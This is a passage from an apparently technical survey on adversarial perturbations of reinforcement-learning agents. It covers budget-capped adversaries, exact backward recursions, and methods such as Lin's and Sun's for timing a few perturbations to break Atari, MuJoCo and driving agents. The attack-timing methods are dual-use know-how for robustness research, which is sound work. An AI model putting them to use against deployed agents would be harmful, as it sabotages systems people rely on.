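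Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in the grid world by using SARSOP, a solver for partially observable problems, to compute a controller against the fixed adversary. The controller had eight internal memory states and earned close to the full reward despite the false reports. It had an advantage, because the adversary could not adapt to it.

Even the best solvers of this kind work only on relatively simple problems, so for the robot tasks the researchers used an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from step to step. They trained it by alternating one agent update with one adversary update. The agent learned from the perturbed observations because using the true states in its learning rule gave worse results. For every method, they trained 21 agents, tested each against six kinds of attack, some in hundreds of variants, and reported results for the agent with median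 robustness. Each cell below gives that agent's return without an attack, then its return under the most damaging attack found. The smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action when the observation changes slightly.

| Method | Hopper ($\epsilon=0.075$) | Walker2d ($\epsilon=0.05$) | Ant ($\epsilon=0.15$) | HalfCheetah ($\epsilon=0.15$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
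| Smoothness penalty only | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| Adversary, no memory | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| Memory, no adversary | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5696 / −513 | 5609 / −886 |
| Adversary and memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| Adversary, memory and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

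Memory alone does little to improve robustness, because an agent that has never encountered false readings has no reason to learn to check them. Combining memory with the adversary raises the return under attack on all four tasks. The smoothness penalty accounts for most of the robustness on Ant, where the observation has 111 components and the network can be attacked in many ways. The penalty is based on a third result of the 2020 paper, which bounds the return an agent can lose by how much a permitted perturbation can change its action probabilities. On HalfCheetah, however, the penalty alone halved the agent's ordinary return.

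The case for a learned adversary without memory is weaker than the 2021 paper claims. The text says that such training beats the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but the paper's own figures show the penalty ahead on all four tasks. Results also vary widely between episodes for several of the averages. On Walker2d, the last two rows have standard deviations of about 1100 and 900, so the penalty added no measurable benefit there. The comparison includes no agent trained on random observation noise, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a learned adversary.

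In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) point out that alternating training also needs about twice as many steps in the environment, because each side has to gather data while the other is held fixed. They avoid training a second learner. The adversary's value is the negative of the agent's, so the agent's critic can identify the worst observation, much as the pessimistic critic of Nie and colleagues identifies the worst action. To make this tractable, they replace the hard limit on perturbations with a penalty for straying from a reference distribution.

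### When the adversary remembers too

An adversary facing a fixed stationary agent does not need memory. If the agent has memory, its next action depends on what the adversary has already shown it, so the adversary should keep track too. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute how this affects the outcome in games small enough to solve almost exactly. They split each step into two half-steps, one for the adversary's report and one for the agent's action, and adapt an existing solver that tightens upper and lower bounds on the value until they nearly meet.

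One test uses Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, cut to 12 decisions of 30 frames each. With a fixed opening screen, the agent could ignore its observations and follow a set sequence of moves, so false observations did no harm. The researchers therefore let the game begin from either of two similar screens that the adversary could pass off as each other. The value of the game was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 with an adversary and no memory on either side, and 0.817 with memory on both sides. Giving both sides memory recovered roughly three fifths of the loss.

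Memory doesn't always favour the agent, and it can help the adversary more even when both have full recall. In a two-step game that the same researchers constructed, the agent's first action affects which state comes next, and the adversary may then report either the true state or one particular neighbour. The game is worth 0.25 to the agent when neither side has memory but 0 when both do, because the adversary can then use a different reporting rule after each first action.

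These results come from very short games. On randomly generated games with four actions, every two additional steps multiplied the solving time by roughly 20 to 30, and a ten-step game took about 37 minutes. This method is far too slow for an episode of 40 tool calls, though approximate solvers could handle longer games.

### A limit that starts afresh at every step

The set $B(s_t)$ depends only on the current state, so this is an always-on adversary, and using a perturbation now doesn't leave it with fewer for later. It still plans ahead, because the term $\gamma V(s')$ lets it give up some immediate damage to steer the agent towards states where it can do more damage later. It may also report the true state for many steps in a row because that does the most harm. In the three-state example, the true state is the most damaging report in state 1 if the agent responds with action 1. The number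 of steps at which such an adversary leaves the observation unchanged is therefore a poor measure of how well it times its perturbations.

Most work on attack timing has developed outside research on state-adversarial decision processes. Nakanishi and colleagues treat studies of how often and when to attack as a separate line of research, aimed at making attacks efficient or hard to notice. They consider only perturbations drawn from an assumed distribution.

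### Perturbations tied to the previous step

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, link the steps in a limited way. Their complaint about the usual model is that it permits wind that blows hard from the southeast at one moment and from the northwest at the next. They keep the cap on each perturbation $p_t$ and add a cap on how much it may change:

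$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$. Going from no perturbation to a full one then takes five steps, and reversing a full one takes ten. The adversary must start before the moment it wants to exploit, as in the aircraft experiments of Marquis and colleagues. Its best choice also depends on its previous perturbation. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, the second cap has no effect.

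To train agents against such adversaries, Liang and colleagues keep a growing collection of policies for both sides. In each round they play every agent against every adversary, compute an equilibrium mixture of the policies found so far, and train a new agent and a new adversary against the other side's mixture. The agent thus practises against a range of opponents, which also addresses the weakness that Vinitsky and colleagues found in training with a single adversary. On five MuJoCo tasks, the resulting agents received on average 45% more reward than the strongest competing method when a new attacker, trained against each finished agent, made temporally coupled changes to the observations. The training takes many rounds, and the proof that it approaches an equilibrium covers only finite-length episodes with a fixed number of discrete actions, whereas the robots in these tasks have continuous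 actions.

Liang and colleagues varied the cap $\bar\epsilon$ and attacked an agent trained by an earlier robust method. The attack did the most damage at 0.02, and less as the cap became looser. A looser cap could never weaken a perfect adversary, since every sequence of perturbations it could use before is still available. Liang and colleagues explain that the tighter cap narrows the search and makes strong attacks easier to find. The unrestricted adversary in this test was therefore not the worst case, and an agent may survive a learned attack only because the adversary searched badly.

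The coupled adversary can still perturb every step, and pausing hurts it because it must then build the perturbation up again. Under a count budget, pausing instead saves perturbations for later. The adversary's state now includes the remaining budget $k_t$. A false report lowers $k_t$ by one and a true report leaves it unchanged. When $k_t$ reaches zero, the adversary must report truthfully. Against a fixed stationary agent, the pair $(s_t,k_t)$ again defines an ordinary decision process, so the adversary can learn its attack in the same way. The agent does not see $k_t$, which gives it another use for memory. If it knows that the budget is two and has recognised two false readings, it can trust every later reading in the episode.

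## An exact solution when the number of perturbations is capped

Adding the remaining budget to the state helps the agent as well as the adversary. If the agent can also see each perturbation after it happens, both sides can calculate their best play exactly. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) showed how in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They objected that robust planning usually assumes every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at the same time. That rarely happens, and an agent that prepares for it becomes too cautious. Their model limits the number of perturbations instead.

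### At most D deviations

The agent plans with estimates of the transition probabilities and rewards, the nominal values $p^0$ and $r^0$. For each state $s$ it also has a set $U_s$ of values that might apply when something goes wrong. The adversary perturbs a step by replacing the nominal values with others from $U_s$. Mannor and colleagues call this a deviation, and they allow at most $D$ of them in an episode of $T$ steps:

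$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[(p_t,r_t)\neq(p^0,r^0)\right]\le D.$$

The budget $D$ caps the number of times the adversary can perturb the environment's response. When $D=0$, the agent faces an ordinary decision process. The adversary can act at every step when $D=T$, so the agent returns to the cautious planning that the model was meant to avoid.

Every step follows the same order:

1. Both sides know the state $s$ and the remaining budget $d$.
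2. The agent chooses an action.
3. The adversary sees the action. It either waits, which leaves the nominal values in place, or strikes, which replaces them and lowers $d$ by one.
4. The environment produces the reward and the next state, and the agent learns whether the adversary struck.

The last assumption is strong. As Grand-Clément notes, an agent that sees only a sequence of states usually can't tell which probabilities produced it. Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which it can. In the first, a visible signal accompanies the deviation, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a crash in a financial market. In the second, the deviation has consequences that almost never occur otherwise. A tool failure that returns an error message satisfies the assumption, but a write that reports success and saves nothing does not.

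### Strike or wait

Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the total reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onward if both sides play optimally. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so $v_{T+1}(s,d)=0$. For an action $a$ and values $(p,r)$, define

$$q_t(s,d,a,p,r)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

The calculation then runs backward from the last step. For $d\ge1$,

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Big\{\underbrace{q_t(s,d,a,p^0,r^0)}_{\text{wait}},\ \underbrace{\min_{(p,r)\in U_s}q_t(s,d-1,a,p,r)}_{\text{strike}}\Big\}.$$

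When $d=0$, the adversary can only wait. Otherwise, it perturbs the agent if doing so gives the agent a lower expected return than waiting would. The comparison accounts for the budget used, because the return after a perturbation is calculated with only $d-1$ perturbations left for later steps.

The comparison is easier to read when a strike only subtracts some amount $g$ from the agent's reward and doesn't affect the next state. Let $W_t(d)$ be the expected damage that $d$ strikes can do from step $t$ onward, before the state at that step is known. The adversary should strike when

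$$g>W_{t+1}(d)-W_{t+1}(d-1).$$

The right-hand side is the value of saving the perturbation for the rest of the episode. It works like the activation cost that Mguni and colleagues impose on their adversary, except that the task and the budget determine it, and it changes from step to step.

This backward method is called dynamic programming. Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that, in general, it works only if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. A count budget meets that condition only if the state includes $d$. Grand-Clément's lecture notes describe the expanded state set as a stack of $D+1$ copies of the original. Each strike moves the game to the next copy, and in the last copy the adversary has no strikes left.

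Mannor and colleagues prove the recursion correct by treating the episode as a game of $2T$ alternating moves in which each side sees everything that has happened. The recursion gives the agent and the adversary policies that are best replies to each other. The agent doesn't need to randomise, but its best action in a given state may depend on $d$.

The running time is of order

$$T\,D\,|S|\,|A|\,(|S|+M),$$

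where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $M$ is the work needed to find the worst deviation at one step. The time grows only in proportion to the cap. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten strikes in 100 steps, but the recursion considers just eleven budget levels at each step. The number of states is a much greater obstacle. Nobody can list every possible transcript of a language-model agent, or state the probability of each tool reply, so in such tasks an adversary has to learn the comparison, for example with neural networks.

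### One strike in three steps

Suppose that an episode has three steps. At each step, independently of the others, the state is critical with probability 0.3 and ordinary with probability 0.7. A strike costs the agent 10 in a critical state and 2 in an ordinary one. The adversary sees the state before deciding, and for now the agent has no defence. (The numbers are invented.)

At step 3 an unused strike is about to expire, so the adversary uses it in either state. Its expected damage is

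$$0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4.$$

At step 2 the adversary compares the damage it can do now with 4.4. It strikes in a critical state and waits in an ordinary one, which gives

$$0.3\times10+0.7\times4.4=6.08.$$

The same comparison at step 1 gives

$$0.3\times10+0.7\times6.08=7.256.$$

A direct calculation confirms this. At least one of the three states is critical in $1-0.7^3=65.7\%$ of episodes. The adversary does damage of 10 in those episodes and 2 in the rest, so the average damage is 7.256.

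The table adds the case of two strikes. A strike is worth using at a step only if its damage exceeds the break-even damage for that step.

| Step | Expected damage, one strike left | Break-even damage, one left | Expected damage, two strikes left | Break-even damage, two left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.256 | 6.08 | 10.984 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 6.08 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |

The break-even damage falls as the episode nears its end and as the budget grows. At step 1, an adversary with two strikes can expect damage of 8.8 from the remaining steps if it waits and 6.08 if it uses one strike now, so its break-even damage is the difference, 2.72. With only one strike, the break-even damage is the full 6.08, because using that strike leaves none for later. If a state at step 1 offered damage of 5, an adversary with two strikes should therefore take it and an adversary with one should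 not. Neither should strike in an ordinary state at that step.

With one strike, the random-timing baseline does 4.4 damage, because it is equally likely to strike at any step. Good timing raises this to 7.256, an increase of 65%. With two strikes, good timing raises the damage from 8.8 to 10.984, an increase of 25%. With three, it adds nothing because the adversary can strike at every step. An experiment with a generous budget is therefore a poor test of whether an adversary has learned when to act.

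A constant penalty per perturbation wouldn't produce the same behaviour as a cap of one. With any penalty between 2 and 10, the adversary perturbs the agent in every critical state and never in an ordinary one. It averages 0.9 perturbations per episode, but 34% of episodes have none and about 3% have three. With a cap of one, the adversary always perturbs the agent exactly once per episode, if necessary in an ordinary state at the end.

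### An agent that can prepare

The agent can now take a precaution in a critical state before the adversary moves. The precaution reduces the damage from a strike there from 10 to 3, but it adds 1 to the agent's loss, which previously included only damage. An agent that saves a backup before an important write makes a similar trade. The adversary starts with one strike.

At step 3, paying limits the agent's loss in a critical state to 4 instead of 10. Its expected loss if the strike is still unused is

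$$0.3\times4+0.7\times2=2.6.$$

At step 2 the agent again pays in a critical state. The adversary can then do damage of 3 or save a strike that would cost the agent 2.6, so it strikes. In an ordinary state it waits, because 2 is less than 2.6. The expected loss is

$$0.3\times4+0.7\times2.6=3.02.$$

At step 1 a strike in a protected critical state still does damage of 3, but waiting now costs the agent 3.02. The adversary waits in both kinds of state, and the agent's expected loss over the episode is

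$$0.3\times(1+3.02)+0.7\times3.02=3.32.$$

The precaution has more than halved the loss, from 7.256 to 3.32, and the adversary no longer strikes at step 1 at all.

The adversary waits at step 1 partly because the agent keeps giving up reward to take precautions while a strike remains unused. Waiting has an expected value of 3.02 for the adversary, of which 2.51 comes from later damage and 0.51 from the reward the agent loses by taking later precautions. Both count as gains for the adversary in a zero-sum game. An adversary rewarded only for damage would strike the same agent in a protected critical state at step 1, because the strike would do 3 in damage, more than the 2.51 expected from waiting. If an adversary rarely acts early, an experimenter should therefore check whether its reward includes what the agent loses by taking precautions.

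The agent stops paying once the adversary has struck. Its action in a critical state at step 3 depends on whether a strike is still possible, so its policy can't be based on the state alone. An agent that pays in every critical state, whether or not the adversary has struck, loses 3.557 on average against an adversary that exploits this. An agent that planned for a strike at every step would behave the same way. Planning for too many strikes adds 0.237 to the average loss here, and planning for none adds 3.936.

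### A shop with sudden rushes

Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a shop that orders stock each morning for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items, which it buys at 5 each and sells at 50. Holding $n$ items costs $2n^2$ a day, and turning away $n$ customers costs $7n^2$. On a normal day the number of customers is random, with a mean of 10. A deviation is a day when 20 customers arrive together.

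Those prices make it hard to guess how cautious the shop should be. If the shop has 10 items when a rush comes, it earns 500 from sales and loses 700 for the customers it turns away. With 15 items it earns 750 and loses 175, so the five extra items are worth 775 on that day. But they also add 250 to the holding cost every day the shop keeps them. With a full stock of 20, a rush benefits the shop, so an adversary would have no reason to cause one.

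The researchers computed policies for different assumed caps and ran them in a simulation where each day had a fixed, independent probability of a rush. They tried three probabilities, with 100,000 simulated runs. They also computed the best policy for a shop that knew the true probability. With a suitable cap, such as the expected number of rushes, the shop did about as well as it would have with this informed policy. It did worse with a cap of zero, which meant ignoring rushes, and with a cap of 100, which meant planning for one every day.

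This supports the cap as a way to adjust caution. It doesn't show how the policies perform against an adversary that chooses the worst days, because the rushes came at random. The shop also can't always tell a rush from a busy normal day. In the simulation's model of normal demand, 20 or more customers arrive on about 0.35% of days, so roughly three runs in ten contain at least one false alarm. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting each such day as a deviation and planning for one or two more deviations than expected.

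### Choosing the cap from a failure rate

An engineer is more likely to know how often a component fails than how many failures to plan for. Mannor and colleagues give a formula that connects the two. Suppose that step $t$ deviates with probability $\alpha_t$, independently of the other steps, and let $m=\sum_t\alpha_t$ be the expected number of deviations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is no greater than

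$$m+\frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

If an agent makes 40 tool calls and each fails with probability 0.05, the expected number of failures is $m=2$. For 95% confidence, $\delta=0.05$ and the formula gives 6.6, so a cap of six is enough. An exact calculation shows that a cap of four is enough, since 95.2% of runs have four or fewer failures. The formula gives a higher cap because it must hold for any set of probabilities with the same sum.

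A cap of two, the expected number, is too low in about 32% of these runs. The formula only ensures that the cap is rarely exceeded, and a run that exceeds it need not go badly. This is why a cap near the expected number did well in the shop simulation. A policy for a cap of two is designed to handle two failures at the worst moments, but most random failures happen at harmless ones, as in the 40-call example from the start.

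Whether failures are independent matters more than the exact choice of $\delta$. Suppose an outage affects one run in ten and makes 20 of its 40 calls fail, while the other runs have no failures. The average is still two failures per run, but because 10% of runs have 20, a cap must be at least 20 to cover 95% of runs. An engineer would have to check the logs for clustered failures before using the formula.

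### Other budgets that fit into the state

The recursion needs only a short summary of what the adversary may still do, and the simplest is the number of perturbations left. Mannor and colleagues also consider deviations of different sizes. A deviation that goes halfway from the nominal values to the edge of the permitted set uses half a unit of budget, so the adversary can choose between a few large perturbations and many small ones. The remaining budget can then take any value between 0 and $D$, so the calculation has to round it to a grid and gives only an approximate answer.

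There are two versions for tasks without a fixed end. The first caps the total number of deviations, and the remaining count works as before. In the second, a deviation at step $t$ uses only $\beta^{t-1}$ units, so later deviations use less of the budget. With $\beta=0.9$, a deviation at step 20 uses about 0.14 units. This version also needs a grid.

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) extends the approach to a wider class of limits. Grand-Clément explains that a limit is $k$-rectangular if, across all possible histories, there are at most $k$ different sets of future possibilities. A cap of $K$ deviations gives $K+1$ such sets, one for each number that may remain. The same idea works for limits on tool failures that an experimenter might want. For example, allowing up to two failed reads and one failed write gives $3\times2=6$ combinations to track. If the rule bans two failures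 in a row, the only extra information needed is whether the previous call failed. Some limits, however, need so many combinations that the table becomes too large. The agent must also still be able to see what the adversary has done.

### When the agent cannot see the deviations

Mannor and colleagues also study a version in which the adversary commits to its deviations before the episode and the agent never learns what they are. The cap now limits the number of states that deviate instead of the number of steps, and a chosen state deviates on every visit. Suppose an action may lead to either $s_1$ or $s_2$ and the cap is one. An adversary that acts during the episode can wait to see which state the agent reaches and use its deviation there. An adversary that commits in advance must choose one state beforehand, and the agent may go to the other.

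Changing what the cap counts can matter as much as the loss of flexibility. In the three-step example without precautions, an adversary that commits to the single state "critical" strikes every time that state occurs and does average damage of 9, compared with 7.256 for an adversary that can strike only once but chooses when. A cap of one therefore limits the number of states in one version and the number of strikes in the other.

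Mannor and colleagues prove that the second version is NP-hard in general, even if each state's possible values lie on a single line segment. A fast method for every instance would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found any. Their proof encodes the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of points in a network that together touch every link. The second version is hard because a deviation in one state changes how often the agent reaches the others, and so how much harm a deviation there would do.

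If only the rewards are uncertain, this interaction disappears. For a fixed policy, the adversary can compute the expected loss from each possible deviation and choose the $D$ that cause the largest losses. Mannor and colleagues show that the agent's best policy can then also be computed efficiently, if the agent may randomise.

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, show how much that condition matters. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions that each earn 1, and the adversary has already committed to removing one of these rewards. An agent that always takes the same action earns nothing in the worst case, while one that chooses between them with equal probability earns 0.5 on average. Randomizing doesn't help against an adversary that strikes after seeing the action, so the agent in the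 original recursion doesn't need to do it.

Wu and colleagues give practical reasons to avoid randomising: doctors would have to justify a randomly chosen treatment, and pedestrians need to predict what a self-driving car will do. They prove that finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is NP-hard, even with two time periods and only one reward that can deviate. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. The agent wants to spread its chances evenly over the final states, so that losing the reward in any one of them does little harm. It could split the chances exactly by randomising, but otherwise it has to assign each intermediate state as a whole, just as each number has to go entirely into one group.

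For this smallest case, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that guarantees just under a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. In tests on 93 problems, it always reached at least 91% of the optimum. They also show that with more time periods and more deviating rewards, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum, unless all NP-hard problems of this type turn out to be easy. The problem is harder still when transitions are uncertain. With a cap of two, it is then NP-hard even to decide whether the agent has a policy that guarantees more than zero reward.

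These results assume that the adversary commits in advance. They don't cover the case where it chooses when to perturb during the episode and the agent can't see the perturbations, as with the false observations of the previous section. The agent would then have to infer the remaining budget as well as the true state. Against a fixed agent whose policy depends only on the current state, the recursion still gives the best possible timing, whether or not the agent can see the perturbations. The maximum over actions is replaced by an average weighted by the agent's known action probabilities. An exact calculation is therefore possible for testing a finished agent in some cases where it isn't possible for training one.

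## Choosing a few moments to attack a trained game-playing agent

The backward calculation isn't practical for an Atari game because there are too many possible screen images to list. So when Lin and colleagues set out in 2017 to disrupt trained Atari agents at only some steps of a game, they settled for a rule of thumb. The existing attack on such agents, by Huang and colleagues, perturbed every frame. Lin and colleagues appear to have been the first to treat the choice of moments as a separate problem for agents with neural-network policies.

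### A cap that turns into a threshold

Under the count budget given earlier, which allows at most $\Gamma$ perturbed steps, they wrote the adversary's problem as

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\right],\qquad x'_t=x_t+b_t\delta_t.$$

The adversary has to choose the on/off switches $b_t$ and the perturbations $\delta_t$ together. Problems that mix on/off and continuous variables are hard in general, and this one is harder because each observation depends on everything before it. A perturbation at step 10 changes the game from step 11 onward, so the adversary can't score the steps separately and pick the best few.

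Lin and colleagues split the problem in two and decided when to perturb before working out how. For the timing they used the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s_t).$$

In the strategically timed attack, the adversary perturbs the step if $c(s_t)\ge\beta$, where $c(s_t)$ measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others and $\beta$ is a threshold set by the experimenter. If the agent has no preference, its choice probably doesn't matter, while a strong preference suggests that the wrong action would hurt its performance. When the adversary acts, it tries to make the agent take its least preferred action.

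In the Pong example, the gap is small while the ball is far from the paddle but large at frame 84, when the agent strongly prefers to move up. A perturbation at that frame makes it move down instead.

Agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, don't produce action probabilities. They learn the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action and take the action with the highest value. Lin and colleagues converted these values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$, and set the temperature $T$ to 1.

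This rule doesn't use the cap $\Gamma$. A higher $\beta$ leads to fewer perturbations but, like a higher activation cost, doesn't set their exact number.

### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each game, they attacked agents trained with DQN and with A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. They varied $\beta$ and recorded the share of steps perturbed and the agent's total reward. They then looked for the smallest share that reduced the reward as much as attacking every step did.

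On average, the timed adversary needed 25% as many perturbations to do as much damage as the always-on one. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

The experiment shows that an adversary can leave out three quarters of the perturbations, but it doesn't show that the rule picks the right quarter to keep. A game score has a minimum, and an adversary that attacks every step may use many more perturbations than it needs to reach it. In that case, a random quarter might do nearly as well. Lin and colleagues compared their rule with attacking every step but not with attacking at random times. Attacking a quarter of the steps also means 250 perturbations in a 1,000-step game, far more than the one or two in the earlier examples.

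### A confident choice may not matter much

The preference gap measures how sure the agent is, which can differ from how much a mistake would cost. The softmax version makes this easy to see. With two actions and $T=1$, the gap is

$$c=\tanh\left(\frac{Q_1-Q_2}{2}\right).$$

If the better action is worth 1 point more than the other, $c$ is 0.46. If it is worth 10 points more, $c$ is 0.9999, and at 100 points it is even closer to 1. An adversary with few perturbations needs to distinguish a mistake that loses 10 points from one that loses 100, but $c$ is nearly the same for both. Policies that output probabilities have a similar problem, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state has a gap of 1 in every state, however little the choice matters.

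The rule can also miss a dangerous moment. Suppose an agent has three actions, two equally good and one fatal, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.5, so an adversary with a threshold of 0.9 would wait, although forcing the third action would end the game.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed the first of these errors in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They compared the preference gap along a drive with a prediction of how far a wrong steering command would push the car off course. The predicted danger was greatest near a corner, from about step 105 to step 135, but Lin's rule tended to choose steps 65 to 95, when the car was on a straight road. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent has a strong preference on the straight because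 it collects more reward there, even though the car has room to recover from a mistake. In Pong and Breakout the two measures rose and fell at similar times, so the preference gap is a better guide in some tasks than in others.

According to Schott and colleagues, Kos and Song (2017) perturb the agent only when its critic estimates a value above some threshold. The agent is doing well at those moments, but again, a single error then need not do much harm. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some researchers do the reverse of Lin and colleagues and attack when the $Q$ values differ little, to keep the attack from being noticed. It also objects that such thresholds are set by hand.

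A more direct approach is to change the agent's action and see whether the final reward changes. *RICE* (2024) does this with StateMask, a method Cheng and colleagues had developed to explain an agent's behaviour. StateMask trains a second network to find steps at which a random action can replace the agent's own without changing the final reward. The other steps are the important ones. Training the second network takes many episodes.

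The right threshold changes during an episode, even if the adversary can measure consequences perfectly, because it depends on how many steps and perturbations remain. If an experimenter adds a hard cap on the number of perturbations to Lin's rule, the adversary uses them on the first states that pass the threshold and may have none left for a later state where a perturbation would do more damage. If the threshold is too high, the episode can end with perturbations unused.

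### Looking a few steps ahead

Sun and colleagues wanted to break an agent with a handful of perturbations. Their first method, the Critical Point Attack, predicts the damage before striking. It needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, which they trained on about 20 million frames. At each step the adversary then does the following:

1. Predict where the agent will be after $M$ steps if nobody interferes.
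2. List every sequence of actions that it could force on the agent over the next $N$ steps, where $N\le M$.
3. For each sequence, predict the state after $M$ steps, with the agent choosing its own actions once the forced ones are over.
4. Compare each result with the undisturbed prediction. If the difference exceeds a threshold $\Delta$, force that sequence. Otherwise wait and repeat the procedure at the next step.

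The comparison uses a danger score $T(s)$ that the experimenter defines for each task:

$$\text{predicted damage}=\left|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\right|.$$

In TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the middle of the road. In Breakout, it is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is falling. Sun and colleagues also tried using the reward as the score, but their reward predictions became inaccurate further into the future.

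The TORCS experiments used $N=1$ and $M=3$, since a bad steering command usually takes a couple of steps to take effect. The adversary tried 200 steering angles at every step. It identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy in a test that compared its predictions with the simulator's outcomes. One perturbation was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control.

The method still has a fixed threshold, and it attacks at the first moment that passes it, even if a better one would come later. Its $N$ perturbations also have to be consecutive. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. With 200 angles, there are 200 options for one step and 40,000 for two.

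This kind of attack depends on accurate predictions, as Lin and colleagues found in a separate experiment in which an adversary used a video-prediction model to lure agents into a chosen state. For targets less than 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies behave randomly and the model's predictions were less accurate.

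### Learning when to strike

Sun and colleagues' other method, the Antagonist Attack, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary whose reward is the negative of the agent's. It needs no prediction model or danger score. At each step, the adversary receives the state and outputs a number $p_t$ and an action. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and it has made fewer than $N$ perturbations, it perturbs the observation to make the agent take that action. The adversary thus learns when to attack under a hard limit on the number of perturbations. Sun and colleagues trained a separate version for each limit from one to five.

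The table gives the number of perturbed steps each method needed to break the agent. A dash means there is no reported result. Lin's rule requires a short list of possible actions, so it can't be used on the last four tasks, where the actions are continuous. For the TORCS comparison, Sun and colleagues trained an agent that chose from a small set of steering angles.

| Task | Lin's rule | Look-ahead | Learned policy |
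|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | – |
| InvertedPendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

The learned policy needed one more step than look-ahead in Pong and Breakout. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy having to explore without any knowledge of the game.

Some of the comparisons overstate the new methods' advantage. Sun and colleagues contrast their one or two attacked steps with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported, but in Sun's own runs Lin's rule needed only 9% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. Those percentages correspond to six and five attacked steps, which implies stretches of about 67 steps in Pong and 111 in Breakout. These are much shorter than a whole game, which fits Sun and colleagues' remark that the learned policy needs three steps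 "in one life cycle". An adversary would presumably have to strike again for each new ball to ruin a whole game of Pong.

The methods also choose actions differently. Lin's adversary always pushes the agent toward its least preferred action, while the other two choose the action they predict will do the most harm. On a straight road, the worst steering angle may be much more dangerous than the agent's least preferred one, so part of the gap between 80 steps and one could come from a better choice of action. Isolating the effect of timing would require changing only the timing and keeping the method of choosing actions the same. Sun and colleagues don't report such a test or a random-timing baseline. Without that baseline, it is hard to say whether the single perturbation that makes Hopper fall needs good timing, or whether one forced action would make it fall at most moments.

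Another weakness of the learned policy is that its input includes the state but not the number of perturbations left, so it must act the same way in a given state whether it has five left or one. This does no harm with a cap of one, because there is nothing left to decide after the strike. With a cap of five, as on HalfCheetah, the adversary can't become more selective as its budget runs down. The training data are also confusing, because the adversary may still choose to strike after reaching the cap, and the algorithm records that choice although it had no effect. Adding the remaining budget to the adversary's input would fix both problems.

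### Perturbing by the clock

A much simpler adversary ignores the state and perturbs the agent at regular intervals. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a PPO-trained agent controlling the four-legged robot Ant in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than 60 tasks for testing robustness. At a fixed perturbation strength, perturbing the observations every 50 steps reduced the agent's reward more than perturbing them every 100 steps. Perturbing the actions every 50 steps reduced the reward more when the perturbations were stronger.

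In another test, Gu and colleagues had a language model produce the false observations from a description of the task, the current state and the reward. These observations did more damage than random noise, and they did more damage when they came every 100 steps than when they came every 500.

Tests that perturb an agent at fixed intervals measure how many perturbations it can take, but show little about when it is weak. In an episode of 1,000 time steps, an interval of 50 gives 20 perturbations and an interval of 100 gives 10, so the more frequent attack should do more harm even if every time step is equally important. Fixed intervals are a reasonable substitute for the random-timing baseline as long as the task has no regular rhythm. A walking robot has a regular rhythm, so an interval that happens to match its stride could perturb it at the same phase of every stride.

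### The same number of perturbations at different times

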